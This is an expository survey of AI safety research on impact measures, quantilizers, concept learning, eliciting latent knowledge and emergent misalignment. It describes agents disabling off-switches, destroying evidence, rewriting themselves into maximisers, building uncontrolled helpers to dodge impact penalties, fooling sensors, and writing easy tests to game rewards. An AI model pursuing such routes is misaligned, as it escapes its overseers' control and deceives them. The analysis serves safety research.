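The trial-and-error version failed with the off-switch because it compared acting and not acting over a single step. An auxiliary goal might give 1 for every step on which the agent is still running, with each step worth 0.4% less than the one before. The agent can then expect 250 if it disables the switch now, and 249 if it does nothing now, because it can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of only 1, although the agent would lose all 250 if it were shut down. Planning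 ahead fixed this, but it relied on a perfect model, which is easy to provide only in a gridworld.

AUP's perfect record is weaker evidence for using goals instead of states than it might seem, because Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. More surprisingly, as few as five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect in the crate gridworld. This supports their idea that what is bad for one goal is often bad for many others.

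In all these gridworlds, the agent did not finish its task when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode and left the agent unable to achieve any of its auxiliary goals, so finishing earned it 1 − λ. Turner and colleagues suggest that designers could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had warned that designers might lower μ a million times while the AI does nothing, and that the next reduction might skip the safe range and lead to dangerous behaviour.

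Wainwright and Eckersley then built a harder test, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), based on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. In SafeLife, an agent moves around the grid and can set off changes that spread chaotically. The agents they trained without an impact penalty performed well but caused large side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied AUP to these larger worlds. Learning values for many random goals would have taken far too much experience, so the agent preserved its ability to achieve only one auxiliary goal. It still completed its tasks and avoided many side effects.

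### Where the measures fail

A baseline of doing nothing works only if doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would crash the car and spill any coffee in it, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling the coffee as it drives. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is hard to define a baseline that works for every task. If people have to choose a sensible one each time, the measure again depends on some of the human judgement it was meant to avoid.

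An agent that compares the present with the starting state has a reason to prevent any change, as the agent that took away the sushi did. A very powerful one might try to stop people from growing up or growing old. The inaction baseline removes this reason, because people would have grown old without the AI too.

The inaction baseline also gives the agent a reason to cancel its good effects. The agent that put the vase back on the belt was returning the world to the state it would have been in without the agent. By the same logic, an AI that cured a patient might make sure she died on the day the cancer would have killed her. The stepwise baseline avoids this because the agent is penalized for each change only once and gains nothing by undoing it. But the agent then has to predict the delayed effects of each action.

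Armstrong and Levinstein worry that news of an AI having done something could by itself affect economic policy and the future of AI, in which case no value of μ would allow useful work without a large impact. They suggest putting the AI in a box that keeps people from seeing whether the AI is on, so that its existence does not itself count as an impact. This would help limit the effects of such news, but if impact is measured by what can be detected, the AI could still lower its measured impact by hiding what it did, for example by destroying evidence, including people's memories.

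Some tasks require a large impact. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, a low-impact AI will not aim the laser that could deflect it, because saving the Earth would be a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein propose dividing the job between two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice works out the laser's horizontal coordinate, considering only futures in which Bob was never turned on. In those futures the laser misses because nobody has worked out the vertical coordinate, so her answer has little impact. Bob works out the vertical coordinate, considering only futures in which Alice was never turned on. With both answers, the laser hits the asteroid. Neither AI has a reason to hide something dangerous in its answer, since this would count as an impact even if the other were off.

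The method depends on the two AIs not knowing about each other. If they were robots and could see each other working, each would have to act as if the other were off while watching it move. They also can't safely turn their behaviour into general rules. Alice might adopt the rule "if Bob is off, nothing happens, and if Bob is on, a nuclear war starts", which has no impact in the futures she considers, where Bob is off. Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to rule out such artificial concepts.

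They also propose letting the AI have a large impact through a single channel. For example, it might recommend one of a thousand stocks, with a random choice replacing its pick if the AI is off. If the chosen stock does best, the AI's owners announce this, and the AI then has to keep its impact low compared with a world in which a random choice led to the same announcement. Since a random choice would succeed one time in a thousand, that world is unusual but not very strange. This partial solution could only help with tasks where people can define success and could achieve it by luck.

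These proposals address particular holes. Armstrong and Levinstein grant that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which may happen before the idea is safe. Naiff and Goel (2023) still called a formal definition of low impact "elusive" in *Low-impact agency*.

### Agents that settle for enough

Even with a good measure of impact, an agent that tries as hard as it can to reduce its impact will look for every loophole in the definition. Some researchers therefore want to limit the agent's effort as well. A mildly optimising agent would paint one car pink, keep the side effects fairly small, and stop once it had done both well enough.

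A satisficer may not be such an agent, though it sounds like one, as Armstrong explained in the 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. His satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a target. If its utility is the number of paperclips and its target is 9, it reaches this target once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. But it could also reach its target by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Unless others punish it for being a maximiser, expected utility will be at least as high after the rewrite, because a maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes does not. The satisficer may well rewrite itself if doing so is easy and working out a detailed plan is difficult.

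A reader of the post supplied an example in which a satisficer can meet its target in expectation only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would take the 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she turns herself into a maximiser.

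Other readers objected that a sensible satisficer would have a utility that stops rising at 9 paperclips. Armstrong replied that this is a maximiser with bounded utility. Such an agent has its own problem, since it can always raise the probability that it has its paperclips by counting them again. But his target-based satisficer behaves strangely too. It would accept one chance in 10^100 of making 10^101 paperclips, because the expected number is 10, whereas the bounded agent would prefer nine paperclips for certain. If the satisficer's makers also required it never to let its expected utility fall below the target, it could blind itself after reaching the target so that no new evidence could lower its expected utility.

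Armstrong's argument shows that becoming a maximiser would be acceptable to a satisficer, and in Sally's case necessary. It does not show that satisficers will usually become maximisers, since a satisficer that finds an easier acceptable plan may never consider rewriting itself. Satisficing still leaves a hole, because nothing in the definition of a satisficer makes it prefer harmless plans.

### Choosing at random from the better plans

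Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which she proposed at MIRI in 2015, limits how often an agent chooses dangerous plans. It begins with a trusted distribution over actions, such as what a person might do in the same situation. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of them at random, with the same relative probabilities as before. If q is 1, it copies the trusted distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions with nonzero probability in that distribution.

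The quantilizer makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If no action has a negative cost, the quantilizer's expected cost is therefore also at most 1/q times the distribution's, even if nobody has thought to measure that cost. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which presents Taylor's proposal, gives the example of q = 0.1, where the expected cost is at most ten times as high.

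Taylor gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and accidentally causes a crash. Suppose it has 10,000 equally likely trading plans, and the most profitable one would cause a crash that costs other people $1 billion. The rest cost them nothing. If the agent picks a plan at random, the expected cost is $100,000. A maximiser always picks the plan that causes the crash. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the best 1,000 plans, so it causes a crash one time in a thousand, and the expected cost is $1 million, ten times the cost of picking at random from all the plans.

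The bound becomes less useful as q gets smaller. With q = 0.001, the agent in this example picks from ten plans and causes a crash one time in ten. With q = 0.0001, it always causes a crash, and the $1 billion bound rules out nothing. If only one trusted plan in a million would achieve a difficult task, q has to be about one in a million for the agent to succeed reliably, and even very rare disasters may become likely. A quantilizer is therefore most useful for tasks that the people or systems behind the trusted distribution could sometimes do themselves.

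Repeated decisions weaken the bound further. If an agent chooses each step with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten steps can be up to ten billion times as likely as in the trusted distribution. Applying the method once to a whole plan avoids this but requires a trusted distribution over whole plans.

Demski and Garrabrant compare quantilizing to choosing from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random apple is probably fine, but an agent that searches hard for an extreme apple might be choosing only among bad ones. They also ask where a trusted distribution would come from. Human demonstrations are one possible source, but people cannot demonstrate what they do not know how to do. Random choice also doesn't help much if all the high-scoring plans are harmful, as they would be if manipulating the market were the only way to make a very large profit.

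Still, the bound gives a quantilizer an advantage over a satisficer. If one trusted plan in a million involves building a maximiser, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses such a plan at most one time in 100,000.

### Limits for language-model agents

Developers also need language-model agents to do only what people have authorised. This requirement overlaps with reduced impact but is different. An agent that reads a colleague's private file exceeds its authority even though it changes almost nothing. Deleting a database on request is a large change, but the agent has the authority to make it.

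*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that limiting an agent's effort in general is probably not worthwhile, because it would weaken useful planning along with harmful planning. It describes limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning as more promising. For example, a model that writes tests for a program and then writes the program itself may learn to write easy tests if training rewards it for eventually passing them. In a method by Farquhar and colleagues, an overseer's approval guides each step and training ignores outcomes beyond a limited time horizon, so the model gains nothing from making its later work easier. The researchers found that this can prevent multi-step cheating, including in an example where the model writes tests and code.

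*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP for language-model agents. The paper lists three limitations of the original method: it has to calculate the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often things will go wrong. The adapted version replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller models or simple rules. Each overseer scores every action the agent is considering, as well as a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else. An action's penalty is λ times the sum, across overseers, of the differences between its score and the baseline's.

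They also adjust λ after every action, using the formula

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)

where the loss is 1 if something went wrong and 0 if nothing did, and η sets how fast λ changes. If the target is 0.05 and η is 0.1, λ rises by 0.095 after a failure and falls by 0.005 after a safe action. Nineteen safe actions therefore cancel out one failure, which is how the method keeps failures to about one in twenty. In tests on a coding benchmark and in games, the rates of violations came close to the targets that Overman and Bayati had set.

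The guarantee assumes that the agent becomes safe if λ is high enough, which in practice means that the baseline action has to be safe. Doing nothing would be unsafe on the winding road, for example. Someone also has to notice each failure, or λ will fall when it should rise. And the guarantee covers only the average over many actions. A failure rate of one in twenty may be tolerable when the failures are untidy code, but not when they cause irreversible harm.

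## Getting an AI to use fuzzy human concepts as intended

Researchers hoped that measures of impact would spare them from having to define harm, but such measures can miss harms that change little else, such as the death of one patient. Developers therefore also want a system that can use fuzzy concepts, such as harm or well-being, which people use competently but cannot define exactly. The system must apply these concepts as people intend, both in situations its examples didn't cover and while it searches hard for cases that score well. The search makes this harder because it tends to lead the system away from the ordinary cases it was trained on.

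An AI does not need a definition of a fuzzy human concept to use it as intended. Kaj Sotala, a research associate at MIRI, distinguishes defining a concept from specifying it. Defining it means listing the conditions something must meet to count as an instance. Specifying it can mean building a system that learns the concept for itself. A reader of Sotala's *My new paper* compared this to teaching someone about the moon by pointing at it and saying "that thing".

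### Four ways to learn the wrong concept

Several simple concepts may fit the same examples. In Yudkowsky's list of subproblems, someone trains a system on photographs of camouflaged tanks and empty forests, but all the tank photographs come from sunny days. The system might learn to recognise tanks, sunny days or bright pixels, and bright pixels are by far the simplest of these. The tank story is a well-worn parable, but *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, gives a similar story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. His laboratory trained a classifier to tell types of bug apart on microscope slides. It was remarkably accurate, but the laboratory had prepared the slides for different bugs on different days, and the classifier was using the size of the air bubbles.

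A system may also learn too broad a concept. Suppose it sees that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "Odd numbers" fits, but so does "odd numbers from 3 to 19", which is almost as simple and covers far fewer numbers. Yudkowsky calls the narrower boundary conservative. A system that has seen twenty burritos and uses a conservative boundary should make a similar twenty-first. With a wider boundary, it might make a poisonous one unless someone had thought to include a poisonous burrito among the counterexamples.

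The pointing problem arises when a system learns about the person who supplies the labels instead of the thing labelled. For example, one user holds strawberries and other objects up to a webcam, and a second user presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. The concepts "strawberry" and "whatever makes the second user press the button" both fit the training data perfectly. A system that learned the second concept might later study the button presser's psychology and find other ways to get the button pressed.

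Finally, a concept can fail when the system's picture of the world changes. Before aeroplanes, people could own land without settling how far up their ownership extended. Once aeroplanes existed, courts and legislators had to decide, and the old idea of ownership didn't give them an answer. Similarly, an AI told to stay inside a box might learn new physics and find a way out that its old concept of leaving doesn't cover.

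### Asking about doubtful cases and staying near the examples

If a system could detect that its examples were ambiguous, it could ask a person to resolve the ambiguity. One method, KWIK ("knows what it knows"), keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and classifies a case only if they all agree. Suppose one hypothesis is that the user cares about the type of tank, and another is that the user cares about brightness. The two hypotheses disagree about a bright photograph of the type of tank that was dark in the examples, so the system asks a person for the label. Under the right conditions, it asks for only a limited number of labels and never makes a critical mistake.

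The guarantee holds only if one of the hypotheses is correct. Otherwise, they may all agree on the wrong answer. Taylor and colleagues add that efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as short lists. One version tolerates some cases in which no hypothesis is correct, but the number of questions it requires can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data. Another method gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one about 95% of the time. This is useful for sorting photographs, but not if a single mistake could be catastrophic. The method also assumes that new cases resemble old ones, which would stop being true if the enemy learned about the classifier and began disguising its tanks.

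An AI that asks questions can still draw a concept too widely. Taylor and colleagues imagine an AI that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and must then make a screwdriver. If it makes whatever its classifier is most confident about, it may produce something very odd, because its counterexamples did not include the odd objects that such a search finds. People can label those objects and retrain the classifier, but neural networks trained this way still make similar mistakes on other objects. The narrowest possible concept doesn't work either, because it covers only the original 10,000 screwdrivers, so the AI could not make a new one.

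One might instead train the AI to make screwdrivers that a second system cannot tell from the originals. But differences are often easier to detect than to remove. If the AI lacks the exact shade of paint used on the handles, the second system will always detect the difference. Taylor and colleagues also suggest accepting only objects that are unambiguously screwdrivers, which would make conservatism depend on solving the ambiguity problem. They are unsure whether "conservative concept" refers to a single thing. Conservatism also makes the AI less useful, because a good new cancer drug may look quite unlike any earlier one.

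### Looking past the sensors

In another example from the same agenda, an AI has to put food in a room, and its trainers check its work with a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button. In state A there is a sandwich in the room. In state B there is a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and the AI has tricked the person into pressing the button. The trainers' measurements are the same in both states.

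Taylor and colleagues suggest starting from a state G in which a person has certainly put a sandwich in the room, and scoring every other state S by how similar it is to G:

U(S) = −(distance between φ(S) and φ(G))

Here φ turns a full description of the world into a short list of features. The AI learns which features to use by finding the ones that best predict what it would observe after various actions. If it moved the camera in state B, it would see that the sandwich was only paper, so φ should put A and B far apart.

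But suppose the AI unplugs its sensors and connects itself to a virtual world that it has programmed. In this state, C, everything it will ever observe can be exactly what it would have observed in A, so φ may treat the two states as the same. To prevent this, Taylor and colleagues look at the moment just before C. The AI can still back out then and see that there is no sandwich, so that moment is far from A. If the features can change only a little from one moment to the next, C must also be far from A. The researchers had not formalised or tested the idea, and it has a possible hole. Many small changes can add up to a large one, so an AI that entered its virtual world gradually might still end up near A.

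In 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center stated a more general version of the pointing problem, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and has learned to predict what the cameras will show. To predict this well, it presumably keeps track of where the diamond is. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing picture, the cameras will show nothing wrong. The AI may still know that the diamond is gone, and people want to be able to ask it.

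The trainers could train a second component, a reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer questions about the vault, using cases where people already know the answers. But two different reporters would do perfectly in training: one that puts the information in the AI's internal state into words, and one that predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe and gives that as its answer. The two reporters disagree only when the person would be fooled, and in those cases the trainers would supply the wrong labels.

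A preference for simple reporters may not help. If the AI's picture of the world is very different from a human one, translating it fully may be more complicated than modelling a human observer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu looked for any conceivable case in which each proposal would produce the wrong reporter, and they found one for every proposal. A method that failed this demanding test might still work on the systems people actually build. An accurate reporter would be valuable even if the AI had no good concept of harm, because people could find out what had happened and judge the harm themselves.

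### Why behaviour does not reveal preferences

Developers could use inverse reinforcement learning, in which the AI infers people's values from their behaviour, instead of labelling examples of what is good. But people make mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer could separate people's preferences from their errors.

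They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. Together these produce the policy π, which is what the person would do in every possible situation:

p(R) = π

To make things as easy as possible for the observer, they assume it already knows π perfectly. It then has to work out p and R. The argument goes as follows:

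1. Every reward function fits. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and simply outputs π. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any preferences.
2. A wrong guess can be very costly. They apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, by which, whatever the AI does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible. The observer cannot rule that function out.
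3. The natural remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that describes it. A program that describes p and R needs only a small addition to apply one to the other and produce π. So no explanation can be much simpler than π itself.
4. Some absurd explanations can be built from π with very little extra code. They are therefore close to the simplest explanations there are.
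5. Any explanation also has an opposite. Reverse every preference in R, and replace p with a planner that does for each reward function what p would have done for its reverse. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same and the complexity is nearly the same, but the person now wants the opposite.

Suppose Ben says he wants to lose weight, and then eats a cake. The table lists the three absurd explanations from step 4 and a sensible one.

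| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and follows π | Always zero | He wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | He wants to do exactly what he does, always |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | He hates everything he does and always picks the worst option |
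| Has human biases | Values both health and cake | He wants to lose weight, but gave in |

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, so preferring simpler explanations would count against it. It would have to specify exactly how strong each bias is. In one experiment, for example, the digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Cultures also disagree about which behaviour is rational, so the explanation has to contain choices that are not in π. They call this part a conjecture. The rest of the argument is a serious problem even without it, because an observer that cannot tell Ben's preferences from their opposites is of little use.

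The result depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was a single symbol, but only if they already knew that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. They show that taking running time into account also doesn't help the observer identify the sensible explanation.

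### Adding assumptions about people

People infer what others want and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that did not come from observation alone, and that an AI would need such assumptions too. They call them normative because these assumptions concern what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake.

A common assumption is that people make random errors but are more likely to choose better options. This gives definite answers, but it handles repeated mistakes badly. If Ben gives in every evening, the AI will conclude that he doesn't much care about his weight. Other researchers build particular biases into the planner, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and then infer the preferences and the strength of the biases together. An AI with the wrong model of people may become very confident in the wrong preferences.

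It might also help to look at what happens inside the person's brain. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he has them. The two goals are opposites, but they lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, an observer could try to tell which goal it had by checking whether it estimated its chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the observer would need to know what the program's variables stand for, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

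The theorem is a limited obstacle, because it rules out only methods that make no assumptions, and designers nearly always make some. But it shows that they cannot check their assumptions by testing how well the AI predicts behaviour, because even the absurd explanations in the table predict Ben's behaviour perfectly.

A problem remains even if the AI correctly works out what Ben wants and that he is bad at getting it. It would often do better by its own measure if it took his decisions away from him. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their framework doesn't yet include anything like mental integrity or self-determination.

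In a 2019 research agenda, Armstrong proposed a set of assumptions. He starts with partial preferences rather than looking for one hidden utility function because, as he had argued earlier, people are not idealised agents. Partial preferences are comparisons that people make in their own mental models between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. People also have preferences about their preferences, such as wanting their morality to be simple. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, the procedure sorts all these preferences by level and combines them from the top down, updating itself after each level. The result is a utility function over whole histories of the world, which would supply the "define" half of the define-optimise split.

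Armstrong estimated that this route had at least a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI. One reader objected that he valued positive conscious experiences but didn't know how to extend this preference to every possible physical system, since he couldn't tell which systems had such experiences. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this. He assigned the difficulty to another part of the agenda, which deals with what the symbols in people's mental models refer to. That seems the right place for it, but it means the agenda needs a solution to a fuzzy-concept problem before it can produce the utility function.

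### Carrying a concept into a changed world

Armstrong later worked mainly on how concepts break down. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he uses "model splintering" for the breakdown of the features on which someone built a goal, and "concept extrapolation" for extending the goal beyond that breakdown. Physicists did this with the concept of energy, whose meaning changed slightly with relativity. Sometimes a concept can be extended in more than one way. "It feels hot today" led both to the temperature of physics and to the study of how people feel heat.

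In Armstrong's toy example, an AI earns reward for images labelled "happy". The training images show smiling people with the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The AI then learns to change the writing, so it can put "happy" on a sad face. At that point, it should notice that the expression and the word no longer always match, and list both as candidates for what its makers meant by "happy". Armstrong and his colleagues published a benchmark that tests for this.

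An even simpler task led to an unexpected finding. Each image has a handwritten 0 above another 0, or a 1 above another 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could also use the upper left curve of one of the zeros, so the images contain hundreds of usable features. The AI can tell which of them matter by looking at more images, without labels. If it sees many with a 0 above a 1, it learns that the top and bottom digits can vary separately, and that it has to ask which one determines the label.

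Armstrong also hopes that extrapolation could solve much of the pointing problem. Suppose an AI learns from videos of happy people. The hypothesis that fits best is that its makers want videos of happy people, and an AI acting on it would fill the universe with such videos. But if designers can rule this out, he expects the next best hypothesis to be that they want actual people to be happy, because that is much simpler to fit to the data than the movements of Jupiter's moons, for example. He calls this a strong belief and says he has not proved it. The reporters in the vault example are a reason for caution, since the AI might reach "people who look happy to the trainers" before "people who are happy".

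Armstrong's attempt at a mathematical theory compares the probabilities that an old and a new picture of the world assign to the same features. For instance, it can compare the predictions of the ideal gas laws with those of a model of bouncing atoms. The framework is so general that it is easy to construct cases in which extrapolation works, and others in which there are too many options and a wrong choice would do too much harm. Armstrong says no theory shows either that extrapolation must work for human values or that it must fail. He is encouraged by history, in which people went from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. But people who agreed on the original words fought over that extension for more than a century, and an AI might have to choose sooner.

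### Whether machines would learn the same concepts anyway

This would be easier if machines naturally formed the concepts that people have. According to the abstract MIRI published, Sotala's 2015 paper "Concept learning for safe autonomous AI" reviews evidence that the brain forms concepts using a fairly small set of rules. An AI built on similar rules might learn similar concepts. Sotala names several difficulties, including that human thought depends on having a body and bears traces of evolution, and that people form concepts together.

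Sotala (2015), in *Concept Safety*, considers the bolder idea that for a given task and given data there is a best way to organise the data, and good learners will find it. A reader, jacob_cannell, argued that this had to be true, because an optimisation problem has only one best solution, apart from different ways of writing it down. Sotala replied that people and machines would then organise data alike only if the same organisation were best for cells and for computer chips, and if the brain had come close to it. He thought the brain might have done so in combining sight and touch, but probably not in abstract mathematics, which is too recent for evolution to have had much effect. jacob_cannell had a good example from vision, where the brain and many artificial networks begin by detecting similar patterns of edges, but harm and well-being are much more abstract than edges.

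The researcher John Wentworth has developed the best-known version of this idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. He proposes that a good abstraction keeps the information about a thing that remains relevant far away from it. In a container of gas, the molecules collide so often that the position of any one of them soon becomes useless for predicting the rest of the world. A short summary, such as the temperature and pressure, remains useful. Any person or machine that has to predict things at a distance would benefit from learning this summary.

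If Wentworth is right, a capable AI will already have concepts such as "diamond" and "person", and its designers need only find them and connect the goal to them. That would be a large partial solution. However, "what the trainers believe" may be just as natural a concept as "diamond", so the pointing problem remains. The stacked digits also suggest that which features seem natural depends on what else a learner has seen. And concepts such as well-being may depend on details of human biology and culture that matter little to a system predicting the world for other purposes.

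### What language models have learned

Language models provide a test of these ideas because they learn mostly from human writing. In a 2025 paper, Changde Du and colleagues repeatedly gave models three objects and asked which was the odd one out. From 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects, they derived 66 dimensions that explained the models' choices. People could interpret most of these dimensions, which resembled those found in human answers. The same year, Chen Shani and colleagues compared language models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models grouped the items much as people do but were poor at judging which items were typical. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for instance. This weakness matters for conservative concepts because an AI meant to make an ordinary burrito has to know which burritos are ordinary.

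An AI can also have a concept without acting on it as intended. In another 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of responding to coding requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model did not. When the work appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, the researchers reported a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

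In a control experiment, they used the same insecure code but had the users ask for it for a class on computer security, and the hostile answers did not appear. So the model had apparently learned more than a habit of writing bad code. It seems to have drawn on a broad concept, something like ill will towards the user, that fitted the original examples but not the class. This is the same problem as in the tank example, with a far more sophisticated learner. In a later experiment, the group trained a model to give outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as though it were living in the nineteenth century. Researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples were enough to undo the damage from narrow training, but somebody has to notice the damage first.

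Some people argue that language models have largely solved the problem of fuzzy concepts, and they have a good case as far as understanding goes. A current model will usually give a sensible answer when asked whether painting the windscreen counts as painting a car pink, or whether Ben's cake was a lapse. Human writing is full of judgements about who made a mistake and what they really wanted, so a model trained on it learns many of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said observation of behaviour could not justify. Its developers still have to decide whose judgements to use, because the writers disagree.

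The case is much weaker for the rest of the deliverable. The fine-tuned models show that a little training can change which concept a model acts on, even when its developers don't intend this. Developers might also use a model's judgement of harm to score another system's plans. That judgement is a learned classifier, like the one for screwdrivers, and it may be right about nearly every plan a person would think of. But a system that searches through millions of plans for the highest score will tend to find the ones the classifier gets wrong.

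## Where the parts depend on one another

Researchers usually study goal stability, agency, reduced impact and fuzzy concepts in separate papers, and they tend to assume in each paper that someone else will handle the rest. Demski and Garrabrant warn against taking even their own division of agency too literally. They call the features that make a real agent hard to analyse "very entangled". For example, an agent can improve itself because it consists of parts. A world much larger than the agent may also contain copies of it, which makes the boundary between the agent and its surroundings unclear.

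The table lists what each of the four parts seems to need from the others. Demski and Garrabrant name one entry, the need for goals to survive a new picture of the world, as an open problem. Most of the other entries are inferences from holes in existing methods.

| Part | Needs from goal stability | Needs from agency | Needs from reduced impact | Needs from fuzzy concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
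| Goal stability | | a way to recognise successors | nothing obvious | goals that keep their meaning when the agent's picture of the world changes |
| Agency | goals that last long enough to predict behaviour | | nothing obvious | a judgement of which influences override a person's choice |
| Reduced impact | a penalty that survives self-modification | a way to count what helpers do | | a judgement of which effects matter |
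| Fuzzy concepts | a system that keeps using the concept it learned | a way to separate people's wishes from their mistakes | a limit on the search for odd cases that score well | |

Reduced impact needs something from all three of the others, which is awkward because researchers hoped to use it before anyone had solved them.

### A helper that the penalty does not count

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an agent for actions that change how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong shows how an agent could avoid this penalty by building a second agent.

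In his gridworld, the agent earns its reward when any robot first reaches a blue button, and the reward shrinks each turn. The only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, which starts eight moves away. Suppose each turn of delay cuts a reward by 5%. The agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goal is then 0.95^8, or 0.66. If the penalty applies to gains in this ability, compared with a world in which the agent did nothing, the agent is penalized whenever it is fewer than eight moves from the red button. A direct corridor leads to the blue button in 9 moves but passes close to the red one. A winding corridor avoids the penalty but takes 28 moves, which cuts the reward from 0.63 to 0.24.

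However, the agent can build a helper from the three parts beside it. The helper can take the direct corridor, so the reward comes sooner if building the helper takes fewer than 19 turns. When the helper is one square from the red button, it could press the button on its next move. But the penalty depends on what the agent itself could do, and the agent is still eight moves away.

This works only if the agent gives up control of the helper. If the helper obeyed orders, the agent could get the red button pressed by shouting "go south", and its measured ability would rise sharply. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to build a machine that ignores its maker, which is a very undesirable effect for a safety measure. The one remaining restriction is that the helper must not press the red button, because the agent could then achieve the auxiliary goal just by waiting.

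Under the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for one turn, even that restriction disappears. Armstrong's argument works for any number of auxiliary goals:

1. Q(action) and Q(nothing), whose difference sets the penalty, both assume that the agent will devote itself to the auxiliary goal from then on.
2. The agent builds a helper that watches it and takes itself apart if the agent ever starts to pursue an auxiliary goal.
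3. Q(build) therefore describes a future in which the helper has dismantled itself, so it equals Q(nothing), and building the helper costs nothing.
4. In fact the agent never pursues an auxiliary goal. It does nothing from then on, so every later penalty is also zero.
5. The helper stays in one piece and can do whatever the agent programmed it to do.

The obvious repair is to count the helper's abilities as well as the agent's, but this requires specifying what counts as a helper and what it could have done. Armstrong points out that the agent might get the same result by setting a boulder rolling past the red button. It makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south, and a robot hard-wired to go straight ahead cannot turn either. By the causal definition of agency, such a robot is an agent only together with whatever built it, so the penalty would have to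 cover the two together. That seems right, but a designer could apply it only by working out what the agent would have built in other circumstances.

In comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong says that identifying subagents in general is unsolved and suspects that it is unsolvable. His critic thinks nobody needs to identify them. The critic argues that it would be enough to add an auxiliary goal of reaching any state except the one before the subagent existed, since building the subagent would then change what happens when the agent does nothing. Armstrong replies that the penalty for building a subagent must also be larger than the penalty for not building one, and that a subagent can control later penalties very finely.

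Helpers defeat only some impact measures. According to Armstrong's summary tables in *Subagents and impact measures*, a helper lets an agent become stronger than the penalty should allow, but not weaker. For example, if the agent has to give its legs to a helper that will not take orders, it can no longer get the red button pressed when it wants, and it is penalised for this loss. Relative reachability penalises only losses, so helpers do not defeat it. But Turner and colleagues penalised gains to stop agents from avoiding shutdown, and the helper removes this protection.

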